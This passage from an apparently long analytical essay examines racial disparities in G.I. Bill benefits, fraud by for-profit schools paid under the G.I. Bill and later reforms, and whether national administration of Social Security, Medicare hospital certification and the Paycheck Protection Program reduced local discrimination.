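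The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Turner and Bound's average gain for all Black men was also too small to distinguish from zero, because the gain outside the South disappeared when they combined the regions.

### Jobs and training

The historian David Onkst studied Black veterans in the Deep South in "First a Negro... Incidentally a Veteran" (1998). He found that by October 1946 the employment service in Mississippi had placed about 6,500 veterans in jobs outside farming. White veterans got 86 percent of the professional, skilled and semi-skilled jobs, while Black veterans got 92 percent of the unskilled and service jobs.

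Some of this split must reflect worse schools for Black children, and the figures do not show how many Black applicants had a trade. But many white Mississippians also had little schooling, and hardly any of them ended up in the unskilled jobs. Althoff and Szerman cite a federal finding that 24 percent of the employers' job orders that employment offices handled in 1946 were explicitly discriminatory. A placement officer who filled those orders as written would have produced much of the pattern without adding any prejudice of their own.

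Black veterans in the South also had trouble getting on-the-job training. In twelve southern states, about a third of veterans were Black, but Black veterans held only 7,700 of the 102,200 training places. In Atlanta, they took part in 6 of 246 programs in March 1946. Nationally, the 1979 survey found that about 10 percent of each racial group had used on-the-job, apprentice or farm training, so the southern figures should not be generalized to the whole country.

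Unemployment pay looks more equal, since more Black veterans than white ones drew it. The flat $20 a week also replaced 87 percent of the average Black veteran's wage, compared with 59 percent of the average white veteran's, because employers paid Black veterans much less. But in some places, officials cut people off for refusing menial work. Onkst reports that only a "few" Black veterans were drawing the payments in the Alabama counties with the largest Black populations.

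### Home loans

Many accounts of the housing benefit report that Black veterans received 2 of 3,229 guaranteed loans in Mississippi in 1947, and that non-white buyers took out fewer than 100 of 67,000 guaranteed mortgages around New York.

Later histories trace the Mississippi count to a survey of thirteen cities by Ebony, a magazine for Black readers. The count therefore leaves out the countryside, where most Black Mississippians lived. The VA kept few records by race, so the magazine probably depended on what local offices or lenders were willing to tell it.

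The exact figure of two may be wrong, but even a large error would not change the conclusion that lenders in those cities made almost no guaranteed loans to Black veterans. If a third of Mississippi's veterans were Black, and they had borrowed at the same rate relative to white veterans as in the 1950 national survey, they would have received around 500 of the loans in those cities.

The New York figure is harder to check. Most writers take it from Katznelson's 2005 book and seldom say who did the counting or when. It covers the suburbs of New York and northern New Jersey, where many developers would not sell to Black families at any price, so it is better evidence about who could buy a suburban house than about how banks treated Black applicants in general. A national housing survey in 1950 implies that non-white veterans held about 2 percent of VA mortgages. At that rate, they would have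 held roughly 1,500 of the 67,000 in the New York figure. If the count is right, these suburbs were far more closed to non-white veterans than the country as a whole.

Over the following decades, the national gap narrowed:

| Survey | White veterans who had used a VA loan guarantee | Black veterans who had |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13% | 5% |
| 1979 | 39% | 29% |
| 1987 | 37% | 32% |

The 1950 figures include business and farm loans. In a 1987 survey, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, but the survey included only 262 Black veterans and excluded those who had already died. Congress had kept extending the program, so veterans could still borrow after Congress banned racial discrimination in housing in 1968.

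Veterans who got their loans late still benefited less than those who got them early. On average, Black veterans bought their first home four years later than white veterans and paid about 19 percent less for it, after adjusting for inflation. The economist Daniel Fetter found that the guarantees brought purchases forward by about five years but did not increase the share of veterans who ever owned a home. Althoff and Szerman also found no lasting effect on ownership for Black or white veterans. The guarantee therefore gave the average veteran some extra years of owning a home, and a veteran who was refused a loan in 1947 lost those years.

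### Equal use and unequal value

Veterans can participate equally in a program and still receive unequal value, because a benefit is worth only what the holder can do with it. The G.I. Bill could pay a white veteran's fees at the University of Mississippi, but a Black veteran could not enrol there. If he took a tailoring course instead, the VA might have spent as much on him as on the white student. In the 1970 census, white men who had completed vocational training earned 9 to 10 percent more than similar men who had not. For Black men, the difference was 1 to 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

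Eden tried to measure this inequality in dollars. She first estimated what the government spent on the average veteran of each race, counting veterans who used no benefits as zero. She then estimated the benefit's cash equivalent, meaning the amount of cash that would have left a veteran as well off as the benefit did.

For a man who would have gone to college anyway, the subsidy is as good as cash. For a man who enrols only because the course is nearly free, it is worth less than it costs. Eden's formula for the cash equivalent, V, is:

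V = G × ((1 − σ)/σ) × [(1 − (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)))/s − 1]

G is what the government spends, and s is the share it covers of the full cost of studying, including the wages a student gives up. σ measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Eden set it at −2.17 for education, using an earlier estimate that the bill raised white veterans' years of college by about 35 percent.

A year of college cost an unmarried white veteran about $1,363, mostly in lost wages, and the government covered 64 percent of it. An unmarried Black veteran gave up a much lower wage, so his year cost $944 and the government covered 89 percent. By these figures, each dollar of subsidy was worth 83 cents to the white student and 64 cents to the Black student. Fewer than half of Black veterans enrolled, though one would expect almost everyone to do so at a discount of nearly 90 percent if the courses were good.

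Eden's averages per veteran, in 1944 dollars, are:

| Benefit | Spending, white | Spending, Black | Cash equivalent, white | Cash equivalent, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | $457 | $522 | $278 | $227 |
| Home loans | $135 | $128 | $117 | $103 |
| Unemployment and self-employment pay | $193 | $227 | $160 | $138 |
| Total | $784 | $877 | $554 | $468 |

The government spent about 12 percent more on the average Black veteran, but the package was worth about 18 percent more to the average white veteran.

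Both results depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. Eden had no figures by race for how long veterans drew unemployment pay, so she assumed that Black and white veterans drew it for equally long. If white veterans drew it for twice as long, total spending falls to about $770 for Black veterans and rises to about $790 for white veterans. The gap in the value of education depends on wages. If wages are equal, the cash equivalent in the model is higher for Black veterans, at $326, than for white veterans, at $278. Eden writes that the data are not sufficient to determine whether there was any discrimination by either measure. Unfair refusals also can't be identified with either measure, because a veteran who was refused every benefit counts as zero, the same as one who wanted none.

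### The Brandeis study and family wealth

Many people have seen a much larger estimate of the gap. In March 2022 the Institute for Economic and Racial Equity (IERE) at Brandeis University published *Interim Report from our GI Bill study*, which put the value of Black veterans' benefits at only 40 percent of white veterans'. The estimate came from an earlier version of Eden's work. It included a further adjustment for segregation in the South, on the reasoning that a dollar is worth less to someone whom many schools and neighbourhoods turn away.

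Eden's published 2023 article does not make that adjustment, and it puts the value of Black veterans' benefits at 84 percent of white veterans'. The largest change from the earlier version was in education, where the cash equivalent for Black veterans rose from $63 to $227. The reasoning behind the adjustment is sensible, but the size of the change shows how much the estimate depends on the model. The 84 percent figure is the better one to cite because it comes from the later, peer-reviewed version.

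The interim report also compared family wealth, using a survey of Americans aged 70 and over. Median household wealth in 1993 was $147,500 for white Second World War veterans and $45,650 for Black veterans. *Not all WWII veterans benefited equally from the GI Bill* (Horvath, 2023), a later summary from Brandeis, states that white veterans' families had 32 times the wealth of Black veterans' families. The medians give a ratio of 3.2, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point.

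The wealth gap cannot be used to measure the effect of the G.I. Bill. IERE did not adjust the figures for education, income or anything else that affects savings. Among households without a veteran, median wealth was $70,000 for white families and $19,900 for Black families, nearly the same ratio as among veteran households. If the bill had been the main cause of the gap, the ratio should have been much wider among veterans. Inheritance, wages and decades of housing discrimination affected both veteran and non-veteran households.

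IERE's comparison of birth years comes closer to showing cause and effect. Service and benefits together raised white men's later income by about $16,000 a year in 2020 dollars. For Black men, the estimated effect was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Althoff and Szerman followed the effects into the next generation by linking fathers in the 1940 and 1950 censuses to their sons' addresses between 1990 and 2025. They had no data on the sons' own education or income, so they used the averages for men of the same race in each son's neighbourhood. Because of their fathers' eligibility, sons of white veterans lived in areas where the share of college graduates was 1.5 percentage points higher and median income was 7 percent higher. For sons of Black veterans, the graduate share was 10.4 points lower, with no clear change in income.

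From this, Althoff and Szerman calculate that the bill widened the gap between white and Black sons' neighbourhoods by 5 points, or 47 percent. To test whether the gap arose because Black families started out with less, they reweighted the white fathers to resemble the Black fathers in income, schooling, home ownership and home state in 1940. This removed only about a tenth of the gap.

The calculation assumes that all veteran fathers were affected in the same way as those born near the 1927 cutoff. Althoff and Szerman could trace only 11 to 17 percent of the Black men they looked for. A 10-point drop among the sons is also surprisingly large, given that the fathers' own college completion barely changed. The conclusion that the bill helped white families more than Black families is safer than the exact percentage.

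Early results in this field have changed before. In a 2022 draft, Althoff and Szerman found that the housing benefits had widened the gap in home ownership by 60 percent, and the interim report repeated that finding. In their 2026 paper, they find no effect on home ownership.

### Attempts at repair

Compensating families requires estimating what a loss from the 1940s is worth today. Eden's gap of $86 per veteran grows to about $6,000 by 2023 at 2 percent interest above inflation, and to more than $250,000 at 7 percent. The choice of interest rate therefore affects the result far more than the disagreement over the original gap does.

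Members of Congress have proposed giving descendants benefits instead of cash. The latest House bill, the GI Bill Restoration Act of 2025, is named for two Army sergeants, Isaac Woodard and Joseph Maddox. Maddox is the veteran who was refused tuition for Harvard. In 1946, a South Carolina police chief beat and blinded Woodard, a Black soldier, hours after Woodard's discharge.

The bill would open today's VA home loans and education benefits to surviving spouses and certain direct descendants of Black veterans of the war. According to *H.R. 1725*, a summary by the legislation tracker Quiver Quantitative, the housing part covers veterans who were denied benefits because of their race, and relatives would have to supply a certification. Many families may struggle to prove that a veteran was refused. When Eden asked the VA for records of its unemployment payments by race, the agency could not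 produce any.

Supporters introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2021 and 2023, and neither became law. Representative Seth Moulton introduced the current version on 27 February 2025. Congress Docket lists its last action as a committee referral on 27 March 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The main court case is Monk v. United States, filed in November 2022. Conley Monk Jr., a Black Marine who served in Vietnam, says that the government refused him unemployment pay in 1971, education benefits in 1976, disability benefits in 1981 and a home loan in 1983. His father had met similar barriers after the Second World War, according to *The Case for Repair for Black Veterans* by the Black Veterans Project, one of the groups behind the suit. Earlier litigation by the group forced the VA in 2021 to release two decades of figures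 on disability claims by race, which showed that the agency had approved Black and white veterans' claims at different rates.

The government asked the federal court in Connecticut to dismiss the case, arguing that it was immune from such a suit. In March 2024 Judge Stefan Underhill refused, writing that the VA should have known by the 1970s that Black veterans faced a higher risk of denial. His ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. Army Times' *Court OKs lawsuit accusing VA of discrimination in disability claims* (2024) predicted a legal fight lasting years, and Black Veterans Project reports no verdict since the ruling.

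Monk's case concerns the VA's own decisions, especially on disability claims. Even if he wins, the ruling is unlikely to help the family of a veteran whose bank refused him a mortgage in 1947, because the bank, not the VA, made that decision.

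## How did schools come to profit from the G.I. Bill?

The G.I. Bill could also fail veterans who received its benefits. Under the 1944 Act, the government paid tuition directly to schools, up to $500 a year per veteran, and thousands of new trade schools opened to collect it. In 1952, Congress switched to paying veterans instead. Since 2009, the government has again paid schools, and some of the old frauds have come back.

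### How the ceiling became the price

The U.S. Congress told the VA to pay each school its "customary cost of tuition" for every veteran enrolled, plus the usual fees, within the $500 limit. At an old college, this tied the price to what other students paid. A new school had no customary price, so the head of the VA could pay it "fair and reasonable compensation" up to the same limit. The agency therefore had to work out what a new school should cost, often from figures the owner supplied.

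Suppose a radio-repair school spends $200 a year teaching each student. It keeps $300 per student if it charges $500, and $100 if it charges $300. Most businesses that charge the higher price risk losing customers to a cheaper rival. But a veteran paid nothing at either price, and his living allowance was the same wherever he studied, so cutting the price would have cost the owner $200 per student and attracted nobody. Spending less on teaching increased the owner's profit as long as the students stayed.

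Price mattered to the veteran only above the ceiling of $500 a year. He could take a more expensive course if he agreed to use up his eligibility faster, according to a guide to veterans' benefits on the National WWII Museum's website (2017). Schools therefore had good reason to charge the full $500. The most notorious case, according to Youth Today's *For Guidance on For-Profit Colleges, Look to the GI Bill* (2011), was a course in sorting baby chicks by sex, priced at exactly the maximum. VA investigators found that 58 percent of the new vocational schools were charging more than was fair and reasonable, and many stretched out their courses to collect more tuition.

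Because low prices did not attract students, some schools competed with gifts. Television-repair schools gave a television to anyone who enrolled, and some veterans dropped out as soon as they had it, according to The Century Foundation's *Truman, Eisenhower, and the First GI Bill Scandal*. These veterans lost only part of their entitlement, which they may not have planned to use anyway.

### What investigators found

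The number of for-profit schools in the United States tripled in the five years after 1944, and in 1949 the VA had more than 7,500 of them on its approved lists. About 2.4 million veterans used the bill at trade, technical and business schools, compared with 2.2 million at colleges.

In January 1950 the head of the VA, Carl Gray, reported that the agency had identified 1,237 schools with irregular or questionable practices. Of these, 963 were for-profit, roughly one for every eight on the approved lists.

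The House of Representatives then set up a select committee under Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat and wounded veteran. *The 85-15 Rule and Related GI Bill Safeguards* (2019), a brief from the advocacy group Veterans Education Success, quotes the main findings of the committee's February 1952 report. The committee found that for-profit schools below college level had falsified their costs and attendance records, overcharged for books and supplies, and billed the VA for students who were not enrolled. Prosecutors had won convictions in about 50 school cases, and about 90 more were pending. The committee had "no doubt" that hundreds of millions of dollars had gone to worthless training.

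Fifty convictions among thousands of schools were too few to establish a loss of that size, but the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, had found that overcharging was common. Charles Eckert, a GAO lawyer, told the House Veterans Committee the same month that two-thirds of the schools it had investigated had overcharged the government. The GAO may have picked schools that already looked suspicious, so the rate among all schools could have been lower. The GAO also surveyed training in six states for Teague's committee and found that newer for-profit schools were targeting veterans with misleading advertising campaigns.

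The state agencies that approved the schools were poorly equipped to stop this. A presidential commission under General Omar Bradley concluded in 1956 that many state education departments had lacked the staff even for their regular duties in 1944, and that some states had practically no standards for approval. The commission also cited an estimate that only 20 percent of the 1,677,000 veterans who had attended for-profit schools by January 1951 had completed their courses. Some of the others may have left because they had found work. The commission had no reliable figures on how many graduates got jobs in their trade.

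Teague's committee thought training at colleges had gone well. The VA paid colleges the same way it paid trade schools, so direct payment alone cannot explain the abuse. Colleges probably saw less of it because most had set their fees before the war and still had civilian students paying those fees.

The committee named tailoring, car repair and cabinetmaking as trades that the schools had seriously overcrowded. Tailoring was also one of the trades toward which VA officials steered Black veterans. A counsellor could therefore steer a Black veteran into a trade that the schools were overcrowding, and the VA would still record his benefit as paid in full. This may be one reason why vocational training did so little for Black men's later earnings, though discrimination by employers could have had the same effect.

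### The 1952 reform

Between 1948 and 1950, Congress stopped paying for hobby courses and barred veterans from for-profit schools less than a year old. Eckert wanted to go further and recommended that the next G.I. Bill give the money to veterans and let them pay their own fees.

Under a 1952 law, Congress gave veterans of the Korean War a monthly allowance that had to cover both tuition and living costs. A full-time student received $110 a month, $135 with one dependant or $160 with more, according to The American Legion (2022). The school received only $1.50 a month per veteran for its paperwork, under the final text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952* (1952). Over a nine-month school year, a veteran with no dependants received $990. He had about $54 a month left to live on if his school charged $500, and about $88 if it charged $200, so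 he now had a reason to choose a cheaper school.

Congress also capped veterans at 85 percent of the students in any unaccredited course that did not lead to a degree. Teague's committee had wanted a cap of 75 percent. The idea behind the "85-15 rule" was that if some civilians were willing to spend their own money on a course, it was probably worth close to its price. To enrol veterans, such a course also had to have been running for at least two years.

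Congress later extended the rule to degree courses, and a for-profit business college challenged it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1978. Although the rule was meant to guard against bad schools, the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it could make benefits "functionally unavailable" to veterans who lived far from any qualifying course and could not move.

The growth of for-profit schools stopped "almost overnight" after 1952, according to The Century Foundation. It is hard to tell how much the change of payee contributed, because Congress introduced the 85-15 rule and the two-year rule at the same time, and the Second World War program was ending anyway. A smaller 1970s program gives some further evidence that the choice of payee mattered. The VA paid schools directly to teach people who were about to leave the forces, and nine schools and two consultants built up an estimated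 $9.9 million more than their costs, according to *Financial Controls Exercised by the Veterans Administration over the Predischarge Education Program*.

### Did the flat allowance push veterans toward cheaper colleges?

Critics of the flat allowance argued that it closed expensive colleges to veterans without money of their own. The Vietnam-era G.I. Bill kept the same design, and Wilson (1978), in *Veterans' Educational Benefits*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, compared it with the 1944 program. In 1978 dollars, a Second World War veteran with an average number of dependants had $2,504 a year to live on, whichever college he attended, provided that its charges were within the ceiling. For a Vietnam-era veteran, the amount depended on the college:

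| Type of college | Left for living costs after average school expenses | Compared with a Second World War veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year public | $2,985 | $481 more |
| Four-year public | $2,742 | $238 more |
| Two-year private | $1,548 | $956 less |
| Four-year private | $873 | $1,631 less |

About 72 percent of veterans attended colleges cheap enough to leave them better off than earlier veterans. This doesn't settle the argument, since the allowance may have led some of them to choose a cheap college.

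Differences between states also support the objection. In Arizona, where public tuition averaged $242 a year, 61 percent of Vietnam-era veterans had used the bill for college, compared with 17 percent in Vermont, where tuition averaged $1,000. But Wilson found that tuition explained less than a third of the variation among states, so the objection is right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size.

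Wilson also examined a compromise in which the government would pay half of any tuition between $500 and $1,500. A veteran who chose a $2,400 college over a $400 one would then pay $1,500 more instead of $2,000 more. Expensive colleges would become easier to afford, and veterans would still have a reason to compare prices.

### The limits of paying the veteran

Correspondence courses show that veterans can have little reason to seek a lower price even when the benefit is paid to them instead of the school. The VA reimbursed veterans for these courses, and by 1978 it was covering 90 percent of the cost, so a veteran who found a course $100 cheaper saved only $10. In 1972 GAO's *Most Veterans Not Completing Correspondence Courses* criticized the low completion rate. In 1979 GAO's *GI Bill Benefits For Flight And Correspondence Training Should Be Discontinued* reported that, in a sample of veterans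 who had finished their training, only 34 percent of those with correspondence training and 16 percent of those with flight training had full-time jobs directly related to it. Vocational schools had been telling the VA that the figure was generally over 50 percent.

Whom the VA pays matters mainly because it can decide who keeps the savings when the price is low. A veteran with a fixed allowance keeps every dollar he doesn't spend on fees. But if the VA reimburses him for nearly the whole price, he gains almost nothing from a lower price, so the seller can overcharge about as freely as if the VA had paid it directly.

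Even a fixed allowance moves some risks onto the veteran. A dishonest school can still talk him into a bad course, without having to get a false bill past the VA, and he then loses money he needed for rent. Because the allowance came monthly, a veteran without savings might also have to borrow if a school wanted its fees in advance, which gives lenders a chance to profit. In 1977 Congress began letting veterans borrow up to $2,500 a year from the government for tuition above $700, because the flat allowance did not cover expensive colleges.

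The government can lose money this way too. Some Vietnam-era veterans dropped out without telling the VA and kept receiving payments, and some schools kept veterans on their rolls who were making no progress. By July 1977 the VA had overpaid $2.5 billion for various reasons and had still not recovered $460 million of it.

### Paying schools again

In 2008, Congress passed the Post-9/11 G.I. Bill, which split the benefit into separate payments for tuition, housing and books, according to GAO's *VA Education Benefits* (2013). Schools again billed the VA for tuition. The benefit was generous, and a rule about a different federal program made veterans especially valuable to for-profit colleges.

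Under this "90/10 rule", a for-profit college could get no more than 90 percent of its revenue from the Department of Education's grants and loans to students. Congress had modelled it on the 85-15 rule, which also tested whether anyone else would pay. But the 90/10 rule did not count G.I. Bill money as federal aid, so colleges could use veterans' benefits to meet the 10 percent requirement, as The American Legion's *Concern about for-profit schools justified* reported. Each dollar from the VA allowed a college to take nine dollars in student aid, so $20,000 in tuition from one veteran allowed it to take $180,000 in aid from other students.

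Colleges recruited veterans accordingly. Robert Muth, who founded a legal clinic for veterans at the University of San Diego in 2012, told Congress that almost all its clients described high-pressure selling by for-profit colleges. Congress closed the loophole in the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, which counted veterans' benefits as federal money for financial years starting in 2023 or later. A college that takes $20,000 from the VA now needs about $2,200 from a non-federal source to balance it.

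Veterans have tended to do worse at for-profit colleges. In a study by a team from several government agencies, summarized by Veterans Education Success (2025), these veterans earned less than those at public colleges, although for-profit colleges charged the VA nearly twice as much for a two-year degree. Their completion rates were 15 percent lower, even after the team adjusted for differences between the veterans. The lower earnings are weaker evidence about the colleges, because veterans who choose a for-profit college may have had poorer prospects to begin with.

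### Enforcement today

The 2021 change does little about unaccredited trade schools. They can enrol veterans, but the 90/10 rule does not affect them because they cannot receive the Department of Education's student aid. In *How predatory trade schools drained $300 million from the GI Bill*, Whitlock and Tran (2026) examined 20 federal fraud investigations that ended in convictions or civil fines, mostly over roughly the past decade, and found that 15 involved unaccredited trade schools.

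One school in New Hampshire charged the VA $14,900 per veteran for a course in organic lawn care that lasted at most five days. The owner quoted $4,900 to an undercover agent posing as a civilian. The school had also let three civilians attend free, and one of them said it had paid him $300 to come. Investigators concluded that the school was padding its civilian numbers to get around the 85-15 rule. Civilian enrollment is evidence of a course's quality only if the civilians are spending their own money.

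The VA limits tuition at most private schools to $30,908 a year but sets no minimum course length, so a school can charge half the annual limit for a week's teaching. The VA also relies on schools to report their own enrolment and prices. Veterans Education Success estimated from 2017 data that only about 3 percent of schools had to report figures regularly under the 85-15 rule, because Congress had exempted schools where veterans made up no more than 35 percent of students. State agencies inspected about 15 percent of schools a year and rarely checked the figures against a class list.

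The VA told Whitlock and Tran that the $300 million was less than 0.3 percent of its education budget over the period, and blamed state officials for ignoring the fraud. The percentage covers only fraud that investigators found and proved, and current and former VA officials suspect that most cases go undetected. The agency has since started giving each school a fraud-risk score and has set up an enforcement division.

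In one of the most expensive of the 20 cases, the VA lost $72 million on a six-week air-conditioning course near Dallas. The owner had told the Texas Veterans Commission that the school was two years old and financially sound, when it existed only on paper and he was about $1 million in debt. A judge sentenced him to nearly 20 years in prison for fraud and money laundering. The commission and the VA had both approved the course's price of up to $20,000. The commission says it has no legal authority to decide whether a school's tuition is reasonable.

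## Does taking decisions away from local officials fix the problem?

Taking decisions away from local officials only partly fixes the problem. When other programs moved decisions from local officials, hospitals or banks to a national agency or a computer, they usually treated people more equally at the step that changed. But this did not help people whom the national rules left out, and in one Indian state a computerized identity check caused some eligible families to lose part of their food.

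### Social Security's national exclusions

The U.S. Social Security Act of 1935 created two programs for older people, one run by the federal government and the other by the states. Under old-age insurance, now called Social Security, workers and employers paid a tax on wages, and a federal agency later paid the worker a pension. Under old-age assistance, states made immediate payments to older people in need, and the federal government covered half the cost up to a limit. *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* (DeWitt, 2010) points out that old-age insurance was the only one of the Act's seven programs in which states had no role.

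County clerks therefore could not keep a covered worker out of old-age insurance. But Congress covered only people regularly employed in commerce and industry, which left out farm workers and domestic servants. In the 1930 census, these two groups made up 65 percent of Black workers and 27 percent of white workers, so a Black worker was more than twice as likely to be left out. Even so, 74 percent of the farm and domestic workers left out were white, because there were almost eight times as many white workers as Black workers.

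Congress extended Social Security to some farmhands and maids in 1950 and to most of the rest in 1954. Before they were covered, they could earn a pension only by also taking a covered job. About 22 percent of farm workers had earned some coverage that way by the end of 1940.

Scholars disagree about why Congress left these workers out. Katznelson and another political scientist, Robert Lieberman, blame southern Democrats who wanted to keep control of Black labour. In History News Network's *The Blindness of Colorblindness*, Katznelson notes that President Roosevelt's advisers had asked to include farm and domestic workers, and that the bill he sent to Congress did so. Two committees with southern chairmen took them out. By Katznelson's count, 17 of the 33 members shaping the bill came from states with legal segregation. Congress also left the same two groups out of the New Deal laws on unions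 and minimum wages.

DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, traces the exclusion to the Treasury instead. The advisers' staff had first proposed it because the government would struggle to collect a wage tax from scattered farms and private homes that kept no accounts, but the advisers overruled them. On 5 February 1935, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau surprised his colleagues by asking a House committee to leave these workers out because his tax collectors could not promise to handle the work. The committee agreed almost without dissent. No southern member spoke for or against the idea during Morgenthau's testimony. The only member who took a side was John McCormack of Massachusetts, who worried that it would be hard to add the workers later.

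DeWitt counts only 10 southerners among 39 committee members. This count probably differs from Katznelson's partly because DeWitt does not treat border states such as Maryland as southern, although they had legal segregation.

The most quoted evidence of racial motives comes from Edwin Witte, who directed the advisers' staff. He recalled that some southern senators feared "an entering wedge for federal interference" in how the South treated Black people. DeWitt shows that Witte was describing the fight over old-age assistance, where federal officials might have cut off a state that discriminated. His recollection is good evidence of why southern members wanted states to run that program, but weak evidence of why Congress left farm workers out of old-age insurance.

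DeWitt's case has gaps too. Southern members who wanted farm workers excluded had no reason to argue for it once Morgenthau had requested the exclusion. DeWitt also suggests that many excluded workers would not have felt deprived, because they would have disliked the tax. But he admits he has no direct evidence of what farm workers thought, and his evidence about domestic workers comes from after 1950. Charles Houston of the NAACP was the only witness to oppose the exclusion. He agreed that collecting the tax from these workers would cost about as much as it raised, and proposed replacing the entire insurance scheme with a single federal welfare benefit.

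*Race and the New Deal* (2024), an essay in the journal Catalyst, offers a third explanation. Farm interests across the country, not only in the South, wanted to stay out of laws written for industry, and the unions did not object. On this view, southern politicians were protecting an economic system that depended on cheap labour, and they used racism as one way to defend it.

On all three accounts, the exclusion was decided in Washington. But national control later had an advantage. Lieberman argues that once Congress widened the coverage, the federal agency paid Black workers as a matter of right, and local politicians could not stop it. Quadagno (1999) writes in *Review of Shifting the Color Line* that by the 1960s old-age insurance could be described as the "only color blind social program in the nation". Pensions still depended on past wages, so people whose employers had underpaid them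 received less.

### Who paid for old-age assistance

Old-age assistance did not exclude farm workers or servants, but it left much more to the discretion of state and local officials. Roosevelt's administration wanted payments high enough for "decency and health", but Congress removed that standard after southern members objected. When planters needed labour, some southern offices halved Black recipients' payments and left white recipients' payments unchanged.

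Even so, many older Black people received old-age assistance. According to the Social Security Administration, Black people made up about 14 percent of those states accepted for the program in 1937–38, compared with about 5 percent of the older population in 1930. Older Black people were more often poor and less often had another pension, so a fair program would also have accepted them at a higher rate than other older people. The figures are national and count people, not dollars, so payments in Mississippi could still have been low.

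How much local officials gave also depended on whose money they were spending. By 1939, more than half the states required nothing from their counties, while others made counties pay between 7.5 and 35 percent of each grant. Fetter (2017), in *Local government and old-age support in the New Deal*, compared counties on either side of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but the funding rules differed. In 1939, 22 percent of people aged 65 and over received old-age assistance. Fetter's estimates imply that this share would have varied as follows:

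| County's share of the cost | If local officials made the final decision | If state officials did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 23% |
| A quarter | 15% | 18% |
| Half | 1% | 12% |

Local officials were the more generous group when the money came from elsewhere, but the less generous one when their own county had to pay. The bottom row is the least certain because no state in 1939 required counties to pay as much as half. But before the Social Security Act, counties in many states paid at least half, and old-age assistance was small.

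Fetter also looked for an effect by race. The census did not record who received assistance, so he used the share of older people with income other than wages as a rough substitute. In the South, where counties' share of funding was 10 percentage points higher, the Black share of these recipients was 0.6 to 0.75 points lower. This is sizeable because Black people's share of recipients in the average southern county was only 2.5 points below their share of the older population. The result nearly disappears when Fetter controls for state debt limits and political preferences, and he calls it speculative. The effect on the total number of recipients is much better established.

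### Medicare and segregated hospitals

Old-age insurance avoided local institutions by paying people directly. Medicare, which began in July 1966, could not avoid them because patients needed hospitals, so the government used its payments to change how hospitals behaved.

Southern hospitals were thoroughly segregated. In a 1955 survey of 67 urban hospitals in seven southern states, only four admitted Black patients without restrictions (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020, *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*). Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned federal funding for institutions that discriminated by race. The government at first asked hospitals to comply voluntarily, but 26 of the 39 southern and border-state hospitals that a federal commission surveyed in 1965 were still discriminating. The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation* calls Medicare's arrival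 the "critical catalyst" for desegregation, because hospitals now had many millions of dollars to lose.

In February 1966 the government created an Office of Equal Health Opportunity and told hospitals they could not join Medicare without the office's certificate. Hospitals had to assign patients to rooms, wards and doctors without regard to race. The office trained hundreds of inspectors, who visited hospitals. They worked with local civil rights activists and Black hospital staff, who knew which wards were really segregated. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that some hospitals tried changing the signs and moving a few patients, but inspectors told them this was not enough.

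In April 1966 the office estimated that only a quarter of southern hospitals complied. By November it had certified more than 7,000 hospitals nationwide, while 214 southern hospitals gave up federal money rather than integrate. Court cases had brought change far more slowly. James Walker Memorial Hospital in North Carolina had spent a decade in litigation and still kept a separate building for Black patients in 1965.

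Enforcement weakened a few months later, when the government closed the office and passed its work to another agency. That agency relied mostly on complaints and made only about 300 hospital visits in 1971. A public health official told Congress that hospitals in the Mississippi Delta moved beds before announced visits to make their wards look integrated.

Federal auditors reported in 1972 that open discrimination had almost vanished in the four cities they examined, but that many Black patients still went to public hospitals. During the auditors' review, five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham together admitted 442 white patients and 12 Black patients. Private hospitals often denied Black doctors the right to treat patients there, so those doctors could not admit their patients, most of whom were Black. Some Black doctors did not want that right, because they were loyal to Black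 hospitals or wanted to avoid extra travel. Some patients also feared that a formerly white hospital would turn them away.

Researchers disagree about how much the campaign improved health. *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality* (Almond, Chay and Greenstone, 2006) estimates that desegregation saved the lives of 5,000 to 7,000 Black infants. It also finds that in Mississippi, deaths of Black babies between one and eleven months old fell much faster in counties with a certified hospital.

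But Black infant deaths were already falling before 1966, and too few Mississippi counties gained a certified hospital late for Almond and colleagues to separate the effect of desegregation from that trend. Anderson and colleagues studied five Deep South states, which gave them more late counties. Before adjusting for the trend, they found that Black infant deaths were about 13 per 1,000 births lower four or more years after a county gained access to a certified hospital. White infant deaths showed a similar pattern, which desegregation is unlikely to explain. The benefit disappeared when they adjusted for changes that affected all counties in the same year. Black infant mortality fell from 45.7 to 31.3 per 1,000 births between 1965 and 1973, and they estimated that access to a certified hospital explained less than 3 percent of that fall.

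Their method also has a weakness. Black mothers in 335 of the 403 counties had access to a certified hospital by 1967, and those in another 43 gained it the next year. If desegregation helped babies across the whole region at once, the adjustment for each year would remove most of that benefit along with the trend. Even so, the claim in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Black infant mortality in the South halved by 1971, largely because of better access to care, is too strong. In the five states that Anderson and colleagues studied, the rate had fallen by less than a third by 1973.

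Some evidence suggests that certification helped older patients, the group Medicare insured. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of the Mississippi Delta by Amy Finkelstein and Robin McKnight, in which access to a certified hospital was associated with 35 percent fewer pneumonia deaths among older non-white people. Certification clearly changed who could enter a hospital, but its effect on how long people lived is much less certain.

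### Banks and the Paycheck Protection Program

Under the G.I. Bill, a lender could refuse a Black veteran and blame the risk, because the government guaranteed only part of the loan. The U.S. government removed that risk in the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020 by fully guaranteeing loans to small businesses hurt by the pandemic. It forgave a loan if the owner spent the money on wages and other approved costs. Private lenders made 11.8 million of these loans, worth about $800 billion.

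Congress set each loan at two and a half times a firm's monthly payroll, and a lender could not charge one owner more than another. But lenders chose whose application to process first. Some received 100 or 1,000 times their normal number of applications, and the first $349 billion ran out in 13 days, so a delay could mean missing the first round. Congress wrote that lenders should prioritize disadvantaged owners, but this was not binding.

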